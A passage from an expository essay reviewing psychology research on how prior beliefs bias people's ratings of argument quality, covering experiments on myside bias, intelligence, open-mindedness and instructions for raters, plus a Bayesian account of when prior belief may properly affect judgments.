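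The results favor the disconfirmation model over its two rivals, because students listed more thoughts and read longer when they disagreed. The thought lists are limited evidence, though, because students wrote them after giving their ratings and in response to the conclusion alone. The lists show what people can say against a conclusion they dislike, which may differ from what they thought while judging the argument for it.

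Reading times don't have this problem, but people may also read unfamiliar arguments more slowly, and Edwards and Smith didn't measure familiarity separately. Later results on reading time have been mixed. Wolfe and Kurby cite two experiments from 2013 in which students read longer, one-sided texts. Whether students agreed with a text rarely predicted how long they spent on it. But Taber and Lodge's students spent one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, and four to seven seconds longer if they knew a lot about politics or had strong attitudes. Students with little knowledge and weak attitudes spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

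### Emotional conviction

Two people can hold equally extreme opinions without caring equally about them. In Experiment 2, Edwards and Smith looked at whether caring makes a difference. They surveyed 212 students at Brown University about the death penalty, tested their factual knowledge of it, and kept those whose scores were close to average. The 85 students in the final sample all rated the argument for abolition and listed their thoughts about it.

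Supporters of the death penalty again rated the argument lower than opponents did, and supporters with strong feelings about the issue rated it lower than those with weak feelings. The test of whether strong feelings widened the gap between the two sides fell just short of significance, so the evidence that conviction increases the agreement effect is suggestive at best. Strong feelings had a clearer effect on what people wrote. Supporters with strong feelings listed more objections than those with weak feelings, but strong feelings didn't lead opponents to list more points in the argument's favor.

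Some of the extra objections repeated an earlier one in different words. Edwards and Smith also saw this in Experiment 1, where one student defending gay adoption wrote that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. In Experiment 2, repetition was most common among people who disagreed with the argument and felt strongly about it. They may have still wanted to object after running out of distinct objections, or emotion may have distracted them from noticing the repetition. If people judge an argument partly by how many objections they can think of, repeating an objection could lead them to rate the argument lower without any new reason.

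Edwards and Smith measured emotional conviction but didn't manipulate it, so something else about these students might explain the difference. A 1992 experiment by Ditto and Lopez provides stronger evidence of a cause. Participants used a rigged saliva test to check themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those who got a result showing the deficiency rated the test as less accurate, waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding it was finished, and came up with more alternative explanations. They had no earlier opinion about the enzyme to defend, so not wanting a conclusion to be true was apparently enough to make people look harder at the evidence for it.

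### Arguments from political campaigns

Everyday arguments rarely have just one premise, though such arguments are convenient for experiments. Taber and Lodge had students rate four arguments for each side of an issue from 0 to 100, after repeatedly telling them to be objective and set their feelings aside. They also said the students would have to explain the controversy to other students. They had edited the arguments to be about equally long and complex on both sides, and earlier groups of students had, on average, found the two sides' arguments equally strong.

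Students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Their prior attitudes accounted for 20% to 30% of the variation in how much their ratings favored one side. The most politically knowledgeable third of students showed a substantial effect in all four comparisons, while the least knowledgeable third showed no reliable effect in three of them.

In the second experiment, students also listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. As in Edwards and Smith's experiments, they had more to say about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of it was critical. Although the instructions told students to concentrate on what made an argument weak or strong, quite a few simply wrote that they liked or disliked it.

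Taber and Lodge also tested what people choose to read. They showed students the sources of 16 hidden arguments and let them open eight. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from groups on their own side 70% to 75% of the time. People choose their own reading outside the laboratory, so their ratings of arguments may understate how one-sidedly they deal with them.

### Agreement and the ability to tell good reasons from bad

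Edwards and Smith wrote all their arguments to be moderately strong, so we can't tell from their results whether halving a rating is a large effect. If Ruth would also have given a hopeless argument for her own side half the rating of a decent one, then her opinion mattered about as much as a large difference in quality. To find out, experimenters have to vary quality and belief in the same experiment.

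Wolfe and Kurby had students judge one-sentence arguments about whether spanking works and whether television violence causes real violence. Half the arguments gave a relevant reason, such as that spanking is ineffective because families who spank young children spank them just as often later. The other half gave an irrelevant one, such as that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programs contain mostly males. Students marked each argument "acceptable" or "flawed", according to whether the reason supported the claim. Wolfe and Kurby then used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from response bias.

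In all three experiments, with 40, 118 and 173 students, belief affected response bias, meaning that students were more willing to call an argument acceptable when they believed its claim, whether or not its reason was relevant. In the second experiment, for example, the more strongly students believed in spanking, the more lenient they were toward arguments for it (a correlation of 0.42) and the stricter they were toward arguments against it (0.24). The pattern for television violence was similar but weaker, and the correlation for arguments against the claim wasn't significant.

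Belief had no reliable effect on discrimination in any of the experiments. Students told relevant reasons from irrelevant ones about equally well on both sides, and those with no strong opinion did no better than the others. Trippas and colleagues found a similar result for syllogisms, and again the data don't establish whether belief lowers the standard or makes the arguments seem stronger.

The result seems to conflict with the idea that people examine disagreeable arguments more carefully. If Carl studies the argument for abolition while Ruth skims it, he should be better at noticing when the reason is irrelevant. But in the disconfirmation model, Carl searches for evidence against the premise or the conclusion, not necessarily for flaws in the reasoning, and evidence against the conclusion counts equally against every argument for it. Remembering that executed murderers can't kill again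 gives him a reason to resist abolition, but it doesn't help him judge whether a particular reason for abolition is relevant. His extra effort could therefore lower his ratings of good and bad arguments alike, which fits the pattern in Wolfe and Kurby's data. They didn't measure effort, so they didn't test this way of reconciling the two findings.

In a later analysis, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) converted ratings of political arguments into two categories and applied signal detection theory. They found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Their direct analysis of the same ratings had shown no such pattern. Whether an analysis finds this effect may therefore depend partly on its assumptions about the rating scale.

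### The size of the effect beside differences in quality

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) made the most direct comparison of belief and quality in three experiments, published in *Cognition* as *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. Participants rated how much they believed each of eight political claims, on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rated one short argument about each claim on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

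The good arguments included relevant evidence, such as the fact that the gun homicide rate in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 comparable rich countries. In the first two experiments, the bad arguments mostly restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. According to a news report on the research, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), the experimenters showed good and bad versions side by side to 49 other people to check that people could see the difference.

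Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the argument. Hedrih reports that in the first experiment the effect of belief was roughly three times that of quality, while a follow-up paper from the same laboratory gives a ratio of about 2.5 for the original research. People who have just stated their opinions may think the experimenter wants them to use them. In the second experiment, half the participants therefore rated the arguments before stating their opinions, and the results were the same.

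Ratios like these depend heavily on what the experimenter compares. For example, the follow-up, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), used good arguments and two kinds of flawed ones. An "authority" argument for legal abortion relied on President Biden's support for it. An "inconsistent" argument included the claim, halfway through, that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable when inconvenient, and then went back to supporting legal abortion. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment with good and inconsistent arguments.

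The table gives the differences in points on the six-point scale. The belief column compares people who found a claim extremely true with people who found it extremely false.

| Experiment | People | Effect of belief | Effect of quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, good versus authority | 152 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 2024, good versus inconsistent | 152 | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| 2025, good versus inconsistent | 112 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

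In the 2024 experiment, the ratio almost doubles if one picks a different kind of bad argument. The belief effect also spans the whole scale of opinion, whereas the quality effect compares two particular kinds of argument, neither of which is gibberish. Most pairs of people aren't at opposite extremes. Someone with no opinion and someone at one end of the scale are three steps apart, and in 2024 their ratings differed by about one point. That is more than the gap between good and inconsistent arguments but less than the gap between good arguments and appeals to authority.

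Belief matters more than quality when strongly opposed raters judge these materials, but this finding doesn't establish a general rule. The effect is still large. If two people disagree strongly about abortion, their ratings of the same argument will differ more, on average, than either person's ratings of a well-supported argument and one that relies on Joe Biden's opinion.

Neither experiment found that the effect of belief depended on the quality of the argument. People on both sides rated good arguments higher than flawed ones by roughly the same amount. Ruth's opinion therefore matters less when she compares two arguments for abolition than when she compares an argument for it with one against it.

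### The same sentences with opposite conclusions

In most of these experiments, the arguments for each side differ in many ways besides their conclusions. The third experiment in the *Cognition* paper came close to removing these other differences. According to Hedrih, each topic had two inconsistent arguments that used essentially the same sentences in a different order, one with a left-leaning conclusion and one with a right-leaning conclusion. The sample had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own politics.

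This rules out the possibility that each side had better evidence for its own conclusion, because the evidence was almost identical. Hedrih concludes that participants' prior beliefs drove the ratings, not the argument. That seems right, but those beliefs may concern the premises as well as the conclusion. Suppose a text says both that abortion protects women's bodily autonomy and that it treats human lives as disposable. A supporter of legal abortion will probably accept the first statement and doubt the second. Given what she accepts, the text does support "abortion should be legal" better than it supports the opposite. An opponent who accepts the second statement and doubts the first will reach the reverse result. Both could be rating the support honestly, but from different premises.

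Marking down an argument because one thinks its evidence is false is more defensible than marking it down because one dislikes its conclusion. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to ask people how strongly they believe each premise, then check whether their view of the conclusion still affects ratings among people who accept the same premises.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested another way agreement could raise a rating without any search for objections. An argument people agree with might remind them of other points in its favor, and they might give the argument credit for these too. If so, they should later have trouble remembering which points the argument contained, and should be more likely to recognize statements that fit their beliefs, whether or not they had read them. The researchers gave their 112 participants a surprise memory test with ten statements per argument.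 Beliefs didn't affect memory consistently across the kinds of argument, and seemed to help memory mainly when the test was hard. The researchers concluded that differences in memory can't explain the agreement effect.

### How far the finding has spread

The replication evidence is consistent but comes from a small group of researchers. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the *Cognition* paper, and it is the 2024 experiment from the same laboratory. Calvin Deans-Browne also co-wrote *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), in which 840 adults in the United Kingdom rated identical arguments about immigration and asylum. Participants rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, whether they were favorable or opposed to immigrants.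 Edwards and Smith, Taber and Lodge, and Wolfe and Kurby all found the basic effect with different materials, so it doesn't depend on one group. But the estimates of how large it is compared with the effect of argument quality come mostly from Deans-Browne and his colleagues.

None of these experiments changed people's political beliefs to see whether their ratings would change too. People who oppose gun control differ from people who support it in many ways, including where they live and what they have read about guns, and those differences, rather than the belief itself, could produce the difference in ratings. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that his next step is to try changing people's beliefs directly.

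### Judging other people's arguments

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has a more favorable view of people as judges of arguments. He claims that they are more objective when they evaluate other people's arguments than when they produce their own. He bases this claim on the *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which he developed with Dan Sperber and which holds that people evolved the ability to reason to persuade others and to evaluate others' attempts to persuade them. A speaker mostly needs reasons for her own side and can leave it to her listeners to find the flaws. Listeners would miss a lot of useful information if they rejected every unwelcome argument, but they would be easy to exploit if they accepted everything they heard.

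He and several colleagues tested this in 2016 with simple logic problems. Participants wrote arguments for their answers and then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when their original answer had been wrong.

The ratings of political arguments don't refute Mercier's comparative claim, because people could be quite biased as raters and even more biased as writers. There is some reason to think they are, since many of the students in Wolfe and Britt's earlier research ignored the other side in their essays, whereas raters do give good opposing arguments more credit than bad ones. Wolfe and Kurby's finding that raters tell good arguments from bad about equally well on both sides also fits Mercier's view, since it means a listener can pick out the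 better of her opponents' arguments, which is much of what she needs in order to learn from them.

The data count against any stronger claim that people are objective when they evaluate arguments about their convictions. Logic problems are an easy test of objectivity, because each has a correct answer and people don't much care what it is. When Carl rates an argument for abolition, he has no correct answer to check against, and he cares a great deal about the conclusion.

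The disconfirmation model also makes it harder to separate producing arguments from evaluating them. To rate an argument they dislike, people have to come up with objections, which are arguments of their own. If people are biased and undemanding when they produce arguments, as Mercier says, they will bring that bias into their evaluations whenever they disagree. The repeated objections that Edwards and Smith found look like an example of this. Students who judged their own objections as critically as the argument in front of them would presumably have noticed that they were repeating themselves.

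## Which raters are less biased, and what instructions change

The experiments so far mostly report averages. A company that collects ratings could try to hire less biased people if some show a much smaller agreement effect than others, but it would do better to change its instructions if nearly everyone shows the effect. Most of the research on who is less biased comes from Stanovich and his colleagues Richard West and Maggie Toplak, who began it in the 1990s.

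### The Argument Evaluation Test

In 1997 Stanovich and West published a test that tries to separate how well people's ratings track the quality of arguments from how much the ratings depend on their own opinions. Each item is a short exchange between a character called Dale and a critic. *How to test rationality?*, a discussion thread on The Philosophy Forum, reproduces an item about a government project to develop a fuel-efficient jet engine. Dale wants the project to continue because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic answers that finishing it will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that $4 billion has already been invested, which is a poor reason to continue because that money is gone either way.

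Participants judge how strong the rebuttal is. The item tells them to assume that the figures are correct, so they have no reason to mark Dale down for a premise they doubt. As a standard of quality, Stanovich and West used the median rating from eight experts, according to a passage from their paper in *How to test rationality?*. They then analyzed each participant's ratings with a regression, which in outline is:

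rating = a + b₁ × (experts' rating) + b₂ × (participant's own opinion) + error

Here b₁ measures how closely her ratings follow the experts' after controlling for her opinion, and b₂ measures how closely they follow her opinion after controlling for quality. Someone who can spot a weak rebuttal has a high b₁ whatever she thinks of jet engines. Stanovich and West found that students with greater cognitive ability tended to judge quality better, as did students who thought more open-mindedly.

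The experts' median rating is a reasonable standard for an argument about money already spent. It is a weaker standard for arguments about strongly held beliefs, because the eight experts may share an opinion on the issue. A rater with the same opinion could then seem good at judging argument quality.

A high b₁ also doesn't imply a low b₂. Suppose Maya and Tom each add one point to any argument they agree with. Apart from that, Maya rates a good argument three points above a bad one, and Tom rates it half a point above. Given a good argument against their side and a bad one for it, Maya rates the good one two points higher, and Tom rates the bad one half a point higher. Maya is the better rater, but they have the same myside bias, and both will pick the argument they agree with when two are equally good.

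### Intelligence

Perkins noticed in the 1980s that more intelligent people tend to think of more arguments overall, but that intelligence has much less to do with how many they think of against their own position. In later experiments, Paul Klaczynski and his colleagues showed people flawed, made-up studies whose results either suited their opinions or didn't. People with greater verbal ability criticized both kinds of study better, but they were just as likely as anyone else to go easier on the results they liked.

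In 2003, Toplak and Stanovich asked university students to write arguments for and against proposals such as letting people sell their organs. The students wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of this imbalance did not correlate with their cognitive ability. Stanovich and West later found the same when students graded other people's reasoning about abortion.

Stanovich and West also looked at opinions that people hold partly because of who they are. Smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge that secondhand smoke is harmful, and George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. They found such differences on 15 issues, and none was smaller among students with higher cognitive ability. This evidence is less direct, since smokers may have read different things about smoke rather than judged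 the same evidence differently.

In the dangerous-car experiment, everyone read the same statistic. One group of students learned that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the U.S. Department of Transportation was considering a ban. The other group read that Ford Explorers were eight times more likely to do so, and that Germany was considering a ban. (The figure was a real one for the Ford Explorer.)

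| | German car in the United States | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would not allow it on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Students above the median in intelligence favored the American car as much as those below it. The 27-point gap in the first row may overstate national bias, because the experimenters named the American car, the Explorer, but not the German one. Students who had often ridden in an Explorer may have doubted that it was so dangerous.

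Nearly all of these participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this narrower range makes correlations with ability smaller. Random error in the bias scores also makes them smaller. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) cites a total score from 13 bias tasks with a reliability of only 0.37, where 1 would mean no random error. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.37 for the bias score and 0.9 for the intelligence test, a true correlation of −0.40 would appear as about −0.23.

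When Berthet reviewed the field, researchers had reliable measures of belief bias but not of confirmation bias. Intelligence could therefore seem to protect people from belief bias alone only because researchers measure belief bias better. But random error in individual scores mostly averages out when researchers compare large groups, and the more intelligent group showed no less bias on any of the 15 issues. Any protective effect among students is probably small.

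### Why intelligence might help only with syllogisms

More intelligent people do show less belief bias on syllogisms. Stanovich, West and Toplak think this is because the instructions tell everyone to decouple, which means setting aside their beliefs while they work through the logic. That takes mental capacity, so people with more of it do better.

In the abortion study, students read only an instruction to grade other students' reasoning. Nothing warned them that their own opinions might bias their grades, so the more intelligent students had no reason to use their greater ability to decouple those opinions from their judgments.

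Some evidence supports this account for syllogisms. In the *Dual Processing in Reasoning* experiment, people reasoned while a second task occupied part of their working memory. The extra load made them reason worse when belief and logic conflicted, but not when belief pointed to the correct answer, which suggests that setting a belief aside takes effort.

Effort may not explain why more capable people differ, though. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), people judged some problems by logic or statistics and others by belief, sometimes against a deadline. When the two conflicted, high-capacity people did better at judging by logic than by belief, even with little time to think, and low-capacity people showed the reverse. The logical answer may come to some people first, leaving them little belief to override. *Better but still biased* suggests another explanation: a general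 tendency to think analytically accounts for the role ability appears to play in how belief affects accuracy on syllogisms. On that view, more able people perform differently because they are more inclined to stop and think, not because they have more capacity to do so.

If the account is right, intelligence should also reduce myside bias once people know they are supposed to set their opinions aside. Comparing syllogisms with arguments about abortion can't test this, because the two tasks differ in more than their instructions. A fair test would use the same arguments and change only the instructions.

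The last of three experiments by Drummond and Fischhoff comes fairly close to testing this account. They told some participants to apply scientific thinking to the article about the Affordable Care Act, and gave everyone an 11-question test of scientific reasoning. If the account is right, the instructions should have helped the best reasoners most. Instead, myside bias was about 0.1 points higher on the seven-point scale for each additional correct answer, and the instructions didn't reliably change this. The result isn't decisive, since scientific reasoning isn't the same as intelligence and the instructions didn't mention opinions. But Taber and Lodge did tell students to set their feelings aside, and the students who knew most about politics still gave the most one-sided ratings.

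### Weak arguments on five issues

A Finnish study gave a more encouraging result. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) had 1,325 people rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One argument was that the world shouldn't use more nuclear power because splitting atomic nuclei by force is unnatural. The researchers asked participants to do their best to be objective and to think only about how well each argument was justified.

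On a scale from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified), people rated fallacies that supported their attitudes 2.63 on average and fallacies that opposed them 1.98. The researchers also scored people on what they call cognitive sophistication, which combines scientific reasoning, actively open-minded thinking, the ability to resist tempting wrong answers, and low reliance on intuition. People with higher scores gave lower ratings to fallacies on both sides, but especially to those on their own side, so agreement affected their ratings less. The correlation between sophistication and ratings was −0.39 for fallacies people agreed with and −0.11 for those they disagreed with.

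This fits the account of Stanovich and his colleagues, because the instructions asked for objectivity. But everyone received the same instructions, so the study can't show that the instructions were the reason. Marin and colleagues also point out that most people already rated opposing fallacies near the bottom of the scale, which left sophisticated people little room to rate them lower. That alone could have shrunk the gap between the two sides.

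Skill in scientific reasoning was associated with less bias in Finland but more in the American experiment, which may be because the arguments differed. All the Finnish arguments in the analysis were bad, so people skilled at finding flaws would mark down arguments on their own side that others let pass. The Americans read about a real study with both strengths and limitations. Skilled readers could find something to criticize in it, and may have been more inclined to do so when they disliked the result.

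Even in Finland, raters' attitudes mattered more than their sophistication. Averaged over the two sides of each issue, attitudes accounted for 21% of the variation in ratings, and sophistication, including its interaction with attitudes, accounted for a further 7.4%. The researchers entered attitudes into the analysis first, so any overlap counted toward attitudes, but attitudes accounted for more of the variation in nine of the ten sets of fallacies. A company that selected raters for their reasoning skills would probably get better, though still not impartial, judgments of weak arguments.

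### Actively open-minded thinking

*Actively open-minded thinking* is the willingness to consider other opinions, look at unwelcome evidence and put off a conclusion, which seems like what an impartial rater needs. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Disagreeing with that statement raises their score.

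People who score high on the questionnaire do better on many tests of rational thinking, but they don't show less myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that scores correlated with all 20 subtests in their group's battery of rational-thinking tests, and predicted performance on 17 of them even after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability. High scorers are also less superstitious and less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Yet in the 2003 experiment, the arguments they wrote were as lopsided as everyone else's. In a study of climate change, liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more than those with low scores. Another team didn't find this pattern, but it also didn't find that open-minded people were less partisan.

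Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox, since avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness. Their main explanation is that convictions are much harder to set aside than ordinary beliefs. You would accept being told that roses on another planet are always brown, but you would want to argue if you heard that people there consider the left-handed morally inferior. Someone may be very open to evidence about roses without being more open than others about moral equality.

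People answering the questionnaire also choose which beliefs they have in mind. It is easier to agree that people should revise their beliefs in light of new evidence when thinking about which supermarket has the better deli counter than when thinking about how one voted in the last presidential election. Religious people may think of their faith when they read the word "belief", which would lower their scores. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20.

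The Finnish data suggest a simpler explanation. In the study by Marin and colleagues, open-minded people rated fallacies on both sides lower by almost the same amount, so the gap barely changed. They were better judges of bad arguments without being less biased, much as Maya is a better judge than Tom. If this also holds for good arguments, open-mindedness is worth looking for in a rater, though not as a way to reduce myside bias.

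According to Stanovich and Toplak, people who show strong myside bias on one issue don't tend to show it on others, but some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. Bias may therefore depend more on the belief than on the person. If so, looking for unbiased people may be the wrong approach, since a company couldn't test raters for impartiality on gun control and then trust them on abortion. It could instead find out which topics produce the most bias and treat ratings on those topics more cautiously.

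### Liberals and conservatives

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Peter Ditto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found similar myside bias in liberals and conservatives, even though conservatives in the United States score somewhat lower than liberals on open-mindedness questionnaires. Participants evaluated information that was the same except for whether it suited their politics. The average correlation between political fit and evaluation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, which is not a reliable difference. Both figures correspond to a gap of about half a standard deviation between ratings of welcome and unwelcome information.

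Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied the same year in *False Equivalence*, arguing that most of the experimenters had not set out to compare the two sides and had chosen issues and materials unlikely to reveal a difference. They also objected to the word "bias", because a side with better-supported prior beliefs has better grounds for doubting contrary information, and researchers can't identify a bias without some standard of accuracy.

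Ditto and his colleagues answered that the experiments covered the central issues of American politics and gave both sides a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. They had also tried to choose experiments in which prior beliefs couldn't easily justify the difference in ratings.

The objection about selection is reasonable, but it shows only that the pooled experiments might have missed a difference, not that liberals are less biased. When choosing raters, the average bias is more useful to know than whether the two sides are equally biased. Neither side is close to impartial, so a group drawn mostly from one side will favor that side's arguments. In a balanced group, the two biases can partly cancel, but the group will still lean one way on any issue where most members agree.

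### Telling raters to be fair

The simplest remedy is to ask raters to be impartial. Edwards and Smith, Taber and Lodge, and Marin and colleagues all did this and still found substantial agreement effects, so asking is not enough to remove the bias. Their results don't show whether it helped a little, because none of them had a comparison group without the request.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston made that comparison in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), using the same kind of death penalty evidence as the 1979 experiment. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first. They found the same pattern in another experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's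 personality.

The difference makes sense if biased people already think they are being fair. Asking Carl to be fair won't change his rating, because he thinks the abolition argument deserves the 3 he gave it. If he has to imagine the same study with the opposite result, he might notice that he would have excused its small sample. This works well for studies because a rater can keep the method and reverse the finding. It is harder with the argument that the death penalty puts innocent people at risk, because no argument for keeping the penalty differs from it only in its conclusion. A rater would have to find an opposing argument of similar quality, and her opinion may affect which arguments she considers similar.

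### Warming up analytical thinking

Drummond and Fischhoff thought people might judge evidence better just after practicing scientific reasoning, so they had some participants take the 11-question test before reading the article about the Affordable Care Act instead of afterwards. The questions cover topics such as control groups and whether a correlation shows a cause. In the third experiment, an additional group took the test first and was also told to apply that kind of reasoning to the article.

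The table gives each group's agreement effect, which is how much higher people rated the study on a seven-point scale when it supported their view of the law.

| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | Test afterwards | Test first | Test first, plus instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | 0.18 | 0.31 | not included |
| 2 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.65 | not included |
| 3 | 824 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

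Taking the test first didn't reliably reduce the effect in any of the experiments. Neither did taking a numeracy test first, which some people did in the second experiment. With the added instructions, the effect was less than half as large as in the group that took the test afterwards, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to use their skills on the task at hand. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the third experiment, the effect was only 0.10 points smaller with the instructions than with the test alone, a difference that chance could easily produce. The comparison group in that experiment also happened to have the largest effect of all three. No group received the instructions without the test, so the test may have been unnecessary. The instructions may also have hinted at what the experimenters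 wanted. Someone designing rating guidelines could reasonably try this approach, but shouldn't count on it to halve the bias.

In the second and third experiments, participants also had to choose the best criticism of the study from three options. The correct answer was that the two age groups the study compared differed in ways other than whether the law affected them. Taking the reasoning test first raised the share who chose it from 73% to 81% in the second experiment and from 69% to 77% in the third. People were about equally likely to find the flaw whether or not they liked the study's result, even though their overall ratings of the study were biased. Jonathan Koehler similarly found in 1993 that agreement with a study's result affected general judgments of the study more than judgments of its specific features.

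A rating project could therefore ask narrower questions, such as whether the cited evidence is relevant to the claim or whether the comparison is fair, before asking which answer is better. Raters would still have to decide how much each flaw matters, and their opinions could affect that decision. A multiple-choice question with one correct criticism is also much easier to write about a health survey than about an argument for abolishing the death penalty.

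## When prior belief may properly affect a judgment of strength

An engineer who receives a design for a perpetual motion machine can be confident that it contains a mistake before she finds one. She has very good reasons to think that no such machine can work, and those reasons count against any argument that implies otherwise. Carl may be in a similar position when he gives the abolition argument a 3, depending on what he knows and what the experimenter asked him to judge.

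### What a doubtful conclusion implies about the premises

Together, the premises of a valid argument can't be more probable than its conclusion, since they can't all be true unless it is. If A and B are the premises and C is the conclusion:

P(A and B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose Carl thinks there is a 10% chance that the state should abolish the death penalty. To be consistent, he must give the premises of any valid argument for abolition at most a 10% chance of all being true. One such argument has two premises: the death penalty puts innocent people at risk, and a state should abolish any punishment that might fall on an innocent person. If Carl is 95% sure of the first premise, he can give the second at most a 15% chance. The first has only a 5% chance of being false, so if the second had more than a 15% chance of being true, there would be more than a 10% chance that both were true.

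Carl can work this out without examining the second premise. His opinion of the conclusion properly limits his judgment of whether the argument is sound, but it is irrelevant to whether the argument is valid, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on how probable it is. So the students who rejected valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions can't justify their answers by their disbelief.

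A similar limit applies to everyday arguments, whose premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it:

P(premises) ≤ P(C) ÷ P(C if the premises are true)

If Carl thinks some set of premises would make abolition 80% likely to be right, he can give them at most a 12.5% chance of being true.

This reasoning justifies low ratings better than high ones. Ruth, who is 95% sure of abolition, may give the premises up to 95%, but she doesn't have to, since people can argue for a true conclusion from bad premises. Consistency also doesn't determine which belief Carl should change. If both premises seemed plausible before he saw where they led, he could become more confident in abolition instead. Someone who always rejected the premises to keep his view of the conclusion could never learn from an argument.

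### Judging a source by what it reports

Many arguments also depend on someone's word. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model this with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. One way to write it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence has no bearing on the claim. Hahn and colleagues treat the ratio as a measure of how informative the evidence is. In their model, it depends partly on how reliable the source is.

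In a simple example, a source has a 0.5 probability of being reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it asserts or denies a claim at random, with equal probability. The source asserts a claim H. Before hearing this, one reader gave H a probability of 0.9 (her *prior*), and another gave it 0.1.

If H is true, the source asserts it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If H is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The calculation does not use either reader's opinion of H.

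Their opinions do matter for whether the source is reliable. For a reader with prior p, the probability that the source is reliable, given that it asserted H, is:

0.5p ÷ (0.75p + 0.25(1 − p)) = 2p ÷ (1 + 2p)

The table gives the correct answers to four questions the readers might face.

| Question | Reader with prior 0.9 | Reader with prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the source to be reliable? | 0.64 | 0.17 |
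| How strongly does the report support H (likelihood ratio)? | 3 | 3 |
| How likely is H now? | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| How much has the probability of H risen? | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The readers should disagree about the source's reliability and about H, but agree about how strongly the report supports H. If "how convincing was it?" means "how much did it change your mind?", the reader who doubted H should give the higher rating, which is the opposite of the usual agreement effect.

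Argument strength corresponds to the likelihood ratio. But when Edwards and Smith asked how far a conclusion "follows", a student might have taken that to mean how probable the conclusion is given the premise. On that reading, Ruth and Carl should give different answers.

People seem to take sources into account fairly sensibly when they have no side to defend. Hahn and colleagues showed short dialogues to 97 sixth-form students in South Wales. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he has read about either one experiment or fifty that found no side effects, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Ratings were higher for more experiments and for the better source, and especially high when Dave had both. The model predicts this, because an unreliable source limits how much the evidence it reports can prove.

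### Scientists judging studies they disagree with

Scientists also rate a study partly by its result. Koehler found this in an experiment with advanced science graduate students and in a survey of working scientists on opposite sides of a controversy (*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, 1993).

In the experiment, Koehler gave the students beliefs about invented scientific issues, then had them rate research on those issues. The students judged reports that agreed with their new beliefs to be of higher quality, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were stronger. Because the issues were invented, the students had no group loyalties or long-held views about them.

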